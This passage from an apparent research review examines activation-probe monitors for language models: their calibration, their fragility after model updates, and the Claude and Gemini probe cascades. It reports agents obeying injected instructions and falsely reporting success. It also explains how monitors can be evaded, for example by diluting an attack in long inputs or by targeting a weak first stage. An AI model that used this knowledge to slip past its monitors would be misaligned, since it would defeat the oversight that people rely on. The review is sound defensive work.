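|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replay with an added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text in a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gap between the model's two answer probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
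| Asking the model, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Before rounding, the original conversation's lead over the best altered version was between 0.004 and 0.014. A lead of 0.01 means ranking about one more pair in 100 correctly. For Gemma 4 12B, the 95% confidence interval for the lead included zero. On the code-review task, the lead was about 0.01 for both models tested. The confidence intervals may be somewhat too narrow because the five runs drew their test cases from the same pool.

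The original activations were more useful in unstable cases, where paraphrasing the post changed whether the hint had made a difference. These made up 13% to 17% of the forum test cases. All the methods did worse on them than on stable cases, and the AUROC of the gap between answer probabilities fell by as much as 0.275. Monitors trained on the original conversation remained the most accurate for all four models, often by a larger margin than before. The model was probably close to switching answers in these cases, so small details of the original run mattered more.

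The researchers also trained monitors on Qwen3-14B conversations without a hint, to predict whether a hint would have changed the model's answer. Original activations helped there too, so the advantage did not depend on observing the model's response to a hint.

### How unique is the window?

All the altered versions still used activations, so the experiment does not compare activations with text. It shows that someone with the transcript and a copy of the model can later recover nearly all the useful information, or essentially all of it with an exact replay. The researchers relied on this themselves, since their "original" activations came from running the recorded tokens through the model again. Monitors trained on live activations performed almost identically, as the information ceiling predicts.

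A model's activations might still reveal things about that model that would be hard to work out from the text. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly. They trained one probe on that model's activations and others on the activations of different models reading the same question. Over the full set of questions, the probe trained on the model's own activations had no consistent advantage.

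This was largely because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. They agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so activations that predicted one model's success also predicted another's. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's activations did on factual questions, but no better on mathematical ones. A plausible explanation is that models memorise different facts, while any model that reads a calculation can represent its difficulty.

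Some tools that turn activations into plain-language explanations may mostly be repeating the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Many of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing words near the activation. On three tasks where paraphrasing could not help, the trained models performed at or near chance.

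### Cheap, accurate and different

The claim that probes need little computation has the best support. McKenzie and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about a million times less computation than the language models they compared it with, if the monitored model is already running. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that a detector that reused a model's activations and added one layer of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computation. They cautioned that attackers had not yet targeted the new detector directly.

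More complex probes can also use little compute. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) started with a linear probe and added terms for combinations of activations only when the first score was uncertain. This used little more compute on average than the linear probe alone and performed about as well as using all the terms every time. On some kinds of harmful prompt, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe.

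Most of the saving disappears if the probe needs its own model. Jiao and Anderson's system took 40 milliseconds per record, compared with 53 for the fastest guard model. A developer also has to pay for labels and for retraining the probe when the model changes.

Probes are accurate mainly on cases that resemble their training data. When Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of training and tested on it, the linear probe's average score on Qwen3-4B fell to 62.6, just above the best guard model's 61.1. On Llama-3.1-8B it fell to 58.3, below the guard model's score.

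A probe may also predict something slightly different from what its name suggests. Raghav's probe flagged an agent about to share a secret even when the agent had permission to share it. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, reports three negative results for methods meant to detect misaligned actions before they happen. As the title indicates, the methods detected the model's situation rather than what it was about to do.

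The third claim, that probes catch hazards text monitors miss, remains largely untested. In the fairest comparisons, using activations instead of text improved AUROC by a few hundredths at most, and most of the text monitors in these studies were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. But two detectors with the same AUROC can still miss different cases. To test the claim, a developer has to give the text monitor the full transcript and comparable training, fix the number of false alarms, and count how many of the text monitor's misses the probe catches.

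## Turning probe scores into alarms

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, but an alarm also needs a threshold. A probe that ranks well overall can fail at a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably low. Suppose 6 of 100 harmless conversations score higher than every harmful one, and the other 94 score lower than every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.94, but an operator who can accept only five false alarms among these conversations has to set the threshold above every harmful conversation's score, so the probe catches none of them.

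Score distributions are usually less extreme than that. If the harmful and harmless scores formed two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch 71% of harmful conversations at a 5% false-alarm rate and 45% at 1%. An operator can't tell from the AUROC alone which case applies.

### Gao's audit

In October 2026, Gao tested whether monitors with a high AUROC could keep to a fixed limit on false alarms and still catch most cases. One test used McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes requests. In another, the monitor predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B was about to refuse a request. The other two involved AI agents. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the results that an agent's tools return, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operates business software through a browser, and the monitor predicts whether it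 will fail its task.

Gao set each threshold on a separate set of harmless cases, aiming for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would be at most 5% or 10%. The table gives the share of positive cases caught at each limit, with the actual false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Test and monitor | AUROC | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, text and activations | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
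| Refusals, text and activations | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo, activations at last token | 0.803 | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
| AgentDojo, text and activations | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 10.5% (0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

Activations did help in the first two tests. At the 5% limit, text alone caught 38% of the high-stakes requests and 61% of the refusals. Even so, neither combined monitor reached the 80% that Gao had set as a target in advance. (About a fifth of the requests in the refusal test also appeared in the training data, but removing them changed the results little.)

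An AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 positive cases. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each of the 82 cases ten times. Gao counted a case as caught if the alarm fired on any attempt in which the agent went on to obey the attacker, and as a false alarm if it fired on any attempt in which the agent did not. The agent obeyed the attacker at least once in 38 cases and failed to obey at least once in 75, so 31 cases counted as both positive and negative.

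The 0.922 figure measures how well the monitor ranked single attempts, while the alarm results count whole cases, so part of the contrast comes from the change of unit. Averaging activations was also a secondary method in Gao's plan. The main probe, which used only the last token, caught 2 of the 38.

At the 10% limit, the main probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, and the combined monitor did so in 15. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a threshold chosen this way would produce 14 or more false alarms only about once in 570 tries. The test tasks evidently differed from the calibration tasks in some way that affected the scores.

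Gao had required at least 40 positive cases, and the AgentDojo test had only 38, so Gao labelled it as having insufficient support. Two more cases would hardly have changed the main finding, because catching none of the 38 makes a true detection rate above about 8% unlikely.

The ten-attempt unit matters more because it represents a system that retries its tasks, and most agents may run only once. When Gao counted only the first attempt, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% limit and the combined monitor caught 2. Other single attempts gave very different results, so the audit does not establish how well either monitor would work in an ordinary deployment.

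An average false-alarm rate can also hide a higher rate for one group of users. At the 5% limit, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its false-alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and 3% overall.

Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can produce a worse alarm. For the refusal test, Gao trained a version of the probe to focus on the part of the ranking with few false alarms. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a similar version for the 5% limit did much worse than the original, so the result doesn't show that this kind of training reliably helps.

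### False alarms add up over repeated checks

Many monitors check a conversation more than once. Let *p* be the chance that one check of a harmless conversation raises a false alarm. The chance that it does not is 1 − *p*. If *n* checks are independent, the chance that none of them raises a false alarm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 1 − 0.599, or about 40%. Five checks give 23% and twenty give 64%.

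Checks of the same conversation are rarely independent, so an operator can't calculate the false alarm rate per conversation from the rate per check alone. If each of ten checks has a 5% false alarm rate, the rate per conversation is 5% when all ten always fire together, for example on the same harmless phrase, and 50% when no two ever fire in the same conversation.

To hold the false-alarm rate to 5% per conversation over ten independent checks, the operator would need a rate of about 0.5% per check. A probe that scored 1,000 tokens independently would need about 0.005% per token. The actual requirement is looser because neighbouring tokens usually get similar scores. Even so, a threshold that works on short messages may fail on long ones, and long inputs have caused failures in probes for Google's Gemini.

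A simpler solution is to set the threshold using whole conversations. The operator records the most suspicious score in each harmless conversation and chooses a threshold that few of those scores exceed. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested this approach on mathematical solutions and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. A single threshold, used at every step, kept false alarms within the chosen limit.

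The share of bad outputs caught depended on which score was used. For solutions by Mistral-7B, at a false-alarm limit of about 30%, a separate model trained to check mathematical steps caught more than 90% of the wrong ones, while Mistral's own word probabilities caught about half. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also counted false alarms once per run, for a monitor that predicts failure from records of an agent's actions. With a 10% limit, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. Neither study used activation probes, but false alarms from probes can be counted the same way.

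### Why a 5% limit needs 59 harmless cases

Suppose an operator scores *m* harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score. This threshold is too low if more than 5% of all harmless traffic would exceed it. For that to happen, every one of the *m* cases must have come from the lowest-scoring 95% of traffic, which has a probability of at most 0.95ᵐ. The operator wants this to be no more than 5%. With 58 cases it is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%, so 59 is the minimum. In general, for a limit α and an accepted risk δ of exceeding it,

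*m* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At the same confidence, a 10% limit needs 29 cases and a 1% limit needs 299. The cases have to be independent, so ten attempts at each of six tasks would not count as 60 cases.

Gao set no threshold in the ST-WebAgentBench test because it had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for the 10% limit. Gao did not report the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success, because an alarm with no threshold never fires.

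None of this uses harmful cases, so it doesn't measure sensitivity. A detector that produced random numbers could pass the same test and would catch almost no harmful cases. To certify a miss rate, the operator needs harmful cases, and the same formula gives the minimum number. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives an example from diagnosing mesothelioma, a cancer. Limiting misses to 5% with 95% confidence would have required setting aside 59 patients with the disease, but the dataset contained only 31.

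The minimum sample also tends to set the threshold too high. On average, a new harmless case exceeds the highest of *m* earlier scores with probability 1/(*m* + 1), which is 1.7% for 59 cases. That is only a third of the 5% false-alarm rate the operator allowed, and a lower threshold would catch more harmful cases. This may partly explain the 64.2% in Gao's high-stakes test, where having only 69 harmless cases meant the threshold had to be the highest score. The refusal test had 372 harmless cases, enough to set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score with the same confidence.

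Even a large sample doesn't guarantee the intended false-alarm rate if it differs from the traffic the alarm will receive. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds for several jailbreak detectors on curated prompts, aiming for 5% false alarms. On messages from real users, one detector's false-alarm rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model it monitored. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved probes between 20 subject areas. AUROC hardly changed, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms in one area gave a median of 7% in others and at least 26% in the worst 5% of cases.

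Sometimes a probe also fails to rank hazardous inputs reliably above safe ones, and a new threshold can't fix that. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested probes for hazards in images and text on benchmarks they weren't trained on. With thresholds reset to give a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the probes caught only 6% to 14% of hazards on average. Using the test labels to choose the threshold barely helped, while probes trained on the new benchmarks caught 34% to 89%.

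### After a model update

A threshold can also stop working when the model changes. In June 2026, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tested frozen probes, which stay unchanged when the model is updated, on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The study trained probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. It trained each probe five times at each of six layers and applied up to twelve updates to each model, for 2,520 combinations in all.

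Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Six fine-tuned the model by adding a small set of trained weights called an adapter. The last one fine-tuned a model that had already been quantized.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
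| Fine-tuning | −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model | −0.06 | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, losing at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of combinations, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text. Alarm performance also fell more than the AUROC losses suggest. The high-stakes probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

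The losses were partly predictable before testing the updated model, using information such as the kind of update, the layer and the spread of the original activations. For updates, monitors or models absent from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.67 to 0.72, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for simple averages of past losses. The predictions are accurate enough to decide which probes to check first, but not accurate enough to replace the checks.

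Repairing probes after a model update was surprisingly easy and required no new labels. The study ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of a model, and fitted a linear map that converts the new activations into the old ones. The old probe then scored the converted activations. Of the 216 combinations tested, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, requiring a repair to recover at least half the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but the personal-information probes returned to about their original 0.855. The operator needs access to both versions of the model, and still has to check the threshold after the repair.

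Two later studies suggest that the damage depends on which tokens the probe uses. The June probes used the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the model starts its reply. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared that position with the last token of the user's request, using frozen probes on 138 versions of eight chat models. All the fine-tuning data was harmless, but 84 of the versions became noticeably more willing to comply with harmful requests.

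In those 84, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the token just before the reply, and at most 3% at the last token of the request. For example, after fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B agreed to list tools for harvesting email addresses. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, this request's score fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at the later token but rose from 0.84 to 0.90 at the earlier one. No harmless request crossed the threshold at the later token in any version, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would not have noticed the missed requests.

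The near-perfect results at the earlier token are partly due to an easy test, in which the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. On requests from other sources, the probes at that token kept a median of 84% of their original separation in the versions that had become more compliant. Still, Tsatsos (2026) got a similar result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using probes that averaged the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. When four base models became chat or reasoning models, AUROC on the main test set changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

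The thresholds were much less reliable than the rankings. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in that set caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in another, even on the base models. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these prompts on the reasoning models.

A probe's confidence does not reliably warn of failure either. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added noise to the activations that a toxicity classifier used. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. They describe the noise as a shift of about one degree, but random noise of the stated size in each of 896 dimensions would rotate the activations by about 30 degrees, so the experiment does not show that small updates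 ruin probes.

Text monitors avoid this problem because they don't depend on the monitored model's internal geometry. The threshold may still need changing if the new model writes differently or attracts different users, but there is no probe to realign or retrain. A probe has the same advantage if it runs on a separate model that stays fixed, as in Jiao and Anderson's system.

### Settings to fix before switching on an alarm

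Suppose a company's coding agent completes 1,000 tasks a day, nearly all harmless, and its reviewers can examine 20. If they review whole tasks, the company should set the threshold using each task's highest score across all steps, including retries. If it later allows more retries, it needs a new threshold.

The review budget then sets the false-alarm limit at about 2%. The company can compare detectors by how many harmful tasks each finds within that budget. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) made this kind of comparison for agents that wrongly reported success. When reviewers could examine 10% of runs, a simple text classifier found 72% of the false reports, and half of its flags were correct. The best language-model judge found 13%. The company could also skip the threshold and review the 20 highest-scoring tasks each day. That always fits the budget, but the review comes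 too late to stop a task in progress.

To certify with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 2%, the company needs at least 149 harmless tasks, drawn at random from its own traffic and checked by hand. Checking 20 each weekday would take about a week and a half. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 149 scores would produce about 7 false alarms a day on average. With 1,000 checked tasks, the company could use the thirteenth-highest score, which would produce about 13 a day and probably catch more harmful tasks. The company also needs a separate set of harmful tasks, from past incidents or staged attacks, to estimate how many the alarm will miss.

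After each model update, the company should run both sets through the new version before release. If only the false-alarm rate has changed, a new threshold may be enough. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that resetting the threshold on harmless inputs restores the intended rate only if those inputs come from the same population as the original ones. Even then, the probe may catch fewer harmful tasks than it did before the update. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), resetting a frozen probe's threshold after fine-tuning raised its average accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts from 60% to only 71%. If the probe still misses too many of the saved harmful tasks, the company has to realign or retrain it before relying on the alarm again.

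## Probes in deployed Claude and Gemini systems

Anthropic and Google use activation probes to screen users' requests to Claude and Gemini. Each company published a study of its design in January 2026. In both designs, a probe scores every case and a language model rechecks a small share.

### Anthropic's two-stage check

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It works in four steps:

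1. As Claude writes, a linear probe computes a score from the activations at each token. A moving average smooths the scores, so a single odd token is unlikely to raise an alarm.
2. If the smoothed score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the user's prompt together with the reply.
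3. The system combines the two scores, using the totals before σ converts them to probabilities: *z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).
4. If the combined score is too high, the system refuses the request.

For example, suppose the probe's total is 2 (a probability of 0.88) and the classifier's is −3 (0.05). The combined total is −0.25, or a probability of 0.44, so a confident classifier can outweigh the probe's high score. But the classifier never receives an exchange that the probe scored below the threshold. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that attackers could exploit this by targeting the weaker first stage.

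Scoring a reply while Claude is still writing it also makes the probe harder to train. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same innocent paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 there. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore average the totals over 16 tokens and weight each position in proportion to exp(*z*). A position with a total of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a total of −4, so training barely penalises the probe for treating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but still heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless exchange. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, leaving out either the averaging or the weighting let more attacks through.

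### Refusals and computing cost

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5's traffic, scoring real conversations without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of those exchanges and left 0.05% of all traffic flagged for refusal.

The false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, since nearly all traffic is harmless. But the shadow deployment does not show how many of the 500 refusals were correct, or how many of the other 999,500 exchanges were harmful.

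Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% refusal rate that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 for an older system, which used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. They also give refusal rates for three newer systems, including Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design. These rates are much closer to 0.05%, and two are below it.

| System | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | Attack attempts | Serious breaches |
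|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The probe's clearest benefit is therefore that it reduces computation. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, but some of that saving came from newer models and better software, so the cascade without a probe is a fairer comparison. The first stage of that cascade was a small language model that accounted for about 77% of its computation. Replacing the model with a probe, which uses almost no computation, leaves 23% of the original total. Escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10% reduces this to 13%, which gives the eightfold saving in the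 table.

### What the attack tests show

Anthropic tested each system by paying outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a serious breach if it got the model to answer more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

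Participants made about 198,000 attempts against the system with the probe over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious breach and no method that got the system to answer all eight questions. The breach rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts was the lowest of the four systems, but a single breach is very little evidence. At the rate for the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 breaches on average, with an almost even chance of one or none.

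Conditions also differed between the tests. The systems guarded different models, and before testing the two cascades, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions with marking criteria. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so such a programme can miss weaknesses that better-equipped attackers would find.

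The results suggest that replacing a language model with a probe in the first stage did not make the system much easier to attack. This matters because Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had tested their earlier probes only on attacks aimed at other detectors.

### Agreement between the probe and the classifier

The same study has some of the best evidence on whether a probe and a text monitor make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared how three detectors ranked the exchanges in the recorded attack attempts: a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, and a second text classifier about a third of that size. The probe's ranking correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the second text classifier's did.

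Combining the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone, with all detectors set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, although it took more compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the score weights that worked best on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

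Error correlation, φ, depends only on which harmful exchanges both detectors miss at their thresholds, so a lower rank correlation does not guarantee a lower φ. The two text classifiers were also unusually similar because Anthropic trained both in the same way on the same kind of data. A text classifier trained differently might have helped as much as the probe did. Still, the comparison supports using a probe alongside a text monitor.

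Combining classifiers can also reduce false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, even when the first stage only decided which cases to pass on. They attribute this to the two stages making uncorrelated errors, so a first stage with a low threshold can remove many of the second stage's false alarms while losing few of its correct detections. They caution that this gain, measured on fixed test data, may disappear against attackers who target the first stage.

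### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because harmful requests can closely resemble ordinary security work. The probes score only what the user sends, whereas Anthropic's also score the model's reply.

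The researchers combined nine error rates into one weighted average. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security 2. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a high weight because attacks are rare. The table compares a simple linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with the probe the researchers selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a text monitor.

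| Test cases | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: ordinary long inputs | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Misses: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses: attacks in long inputs | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
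| Misses: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses: attacks disguised by an AI model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The selected probe came fairly close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. (The weighted errors match the separate rates only if a missed attack has a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With the stated weights, they would be about 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash, so the order would stay the same.)

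The two detectors also had different weaknesses. The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks and fewer attacks in long inputs, while Flash missed about half as many attacks that developed over several turns or that an AI model had disguised. This suggests that each could correct some of the other's errors, although the figures cover whole categories and don't show whether both missed the same individual attacks.

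Kramár and colleagues built a cascade that uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining cases to Flash. Anthropic's system, by contrast, rechecks every high score. When Google's cascade sent 8% of cases to Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything also did better than Flash.

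The error bars are wide, and most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving. The researchers also used the test data to choose the best share to send, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it is.

Every detector missed some of the known jailbreaks or disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

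### Why the linear probe missed attacks in long inputs

The linear probe's worst result, a miss rate of 99%, comes from averaging. Its score for an input of *n* tokens is

(1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *x*ⱼ.

Suppose a probe scores each token of a 500-token attack at 5 and each token of harmless code at −1. The attack alone averages 5 and triggers an alarm. If the attacker places it among 500,000 tokens of code, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for the code alone. Inputs in the Gemini tests could be twice that long.

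An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, has the same problem to a lesser degree. If each attack token gets 100 times the weight of a code token, the attack still has only 9% of the total weight, and the score is about −0.45. The attention probe in the study missed 88% of attacks in long inputs.

One solution is to use the highest token score instead of the average, since extra harmless text can't lower the maximum. However, each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Probes that used the maximum missed almost no attacks in long inputs, but most raised far more false alarms on ordinary long inputs. The false alarm rate was 8% for one version and 82% for another.

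The selected probe is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the input, takes a weighted average within each window, and uses the highest of these averages:

score = max over *t* of (Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ), with *j* running from *t* − 9 to *t*.

Here *v*ⱼ is how alarming token *j* is and *a*ⱼ is how much that token counts. The full probe does this with ten sets of learned weights. Harmless text elsewhere in the input does not dilute an alarming passage, and one odd token has less influence than it would on a simple maximum. This cut the miss rate to 3%, with false alarms on 1.2% of ordinary long inputs.

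The researchers trained this probe only on short inputs. An attention probe trained on long inputs performed about as well, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but cost 22 times as much to train as one trained on short inputs. The probe's design affected error more than random variation between training runs did. Keeping the best of 100 training runs lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while switching from the linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points.

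Anthropic had the same problem in 2025, when a probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest language model in the comparison. Anthropic's moving average reduces the problem in a similar way to Google's windows. However, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cut their recorded attacks to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with classifiers, so that comparison does not cover inputs as long as Google's.

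Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini products, but the error rates they give come from test datasets, not live traffic.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic extended its probes to cyberattacks during 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks* reported that probes on Claude Opus 4.6 flagged possible misuse in real time and that Anthropic could block suspicious traffic. Flags did not trigger blocking on Claude Mythos Preview, which only vetted partners could use. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity part of that model's system card, the probes monitored three categories of use, from computer worms to searching for software flaws.

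Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, uses the two-stage design. A probe screens all traffic for cyberattack requests and sends suspicious cases to a language-model classifier. The probe and classifier together determine whether to block them. Anthropic (2026) also lists classifiers for biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on frontier AI.

Anthropic's apps usually pass a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tell the user. Developers who connect to Fable 5 through their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a similar fallback. The fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive than an outright refusal would, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic can therefore accept more false alarms. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many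 requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the dangerous ones.

Tech Jacks Solutions reported in June that Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is hard to compare with the 0.05% refusal rate from January, because a session can contain many exchanges and the new classifiers cover more subjects.

The safeguards were difficult to defeat in tests, though not impossible:

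- In 410 runs of a test that asks the model to exploit flaws in a web browser's code, the safeguards flagged 407, after an average of 27 turns.
- An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards.
- Participants in a public reward programme made about 100,000 attempts on a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, and none that worked on most tasks.
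- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one.

Anthropic reports these results for the whole system, so it is unclear how many of the attacks the probe caught or missed. The average of 27 turns also shows that an agent may do a good deal of work before an alarm stops it.

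Shortly after the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way to get past the safeguards and make Fable 5 identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops this technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an August update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the update still blocked the same harmful requests, most of the earlier biology flags were false alarms. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported that the new model had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its cybersecurity safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another current model.

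### Steering and human review in practice

Anthropic briefly used steering in a public product. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the first version of Fable 5's safeguards handled requests about frontier AI development by altering users' queries and steering the model without telling them. Within 48 hours, Anthropic had replaced this with the visible fallback to Opus. The steering was meant to withhold help, not correct mistakes, so the episode is not evidence of whether steering could repair a wrong answer. It does illustrate a practical advantage of flagging, which is that users who learn that a harmless request triggered a fallback can rephrase it or complain. They may never find out if steering has made an answer worse.

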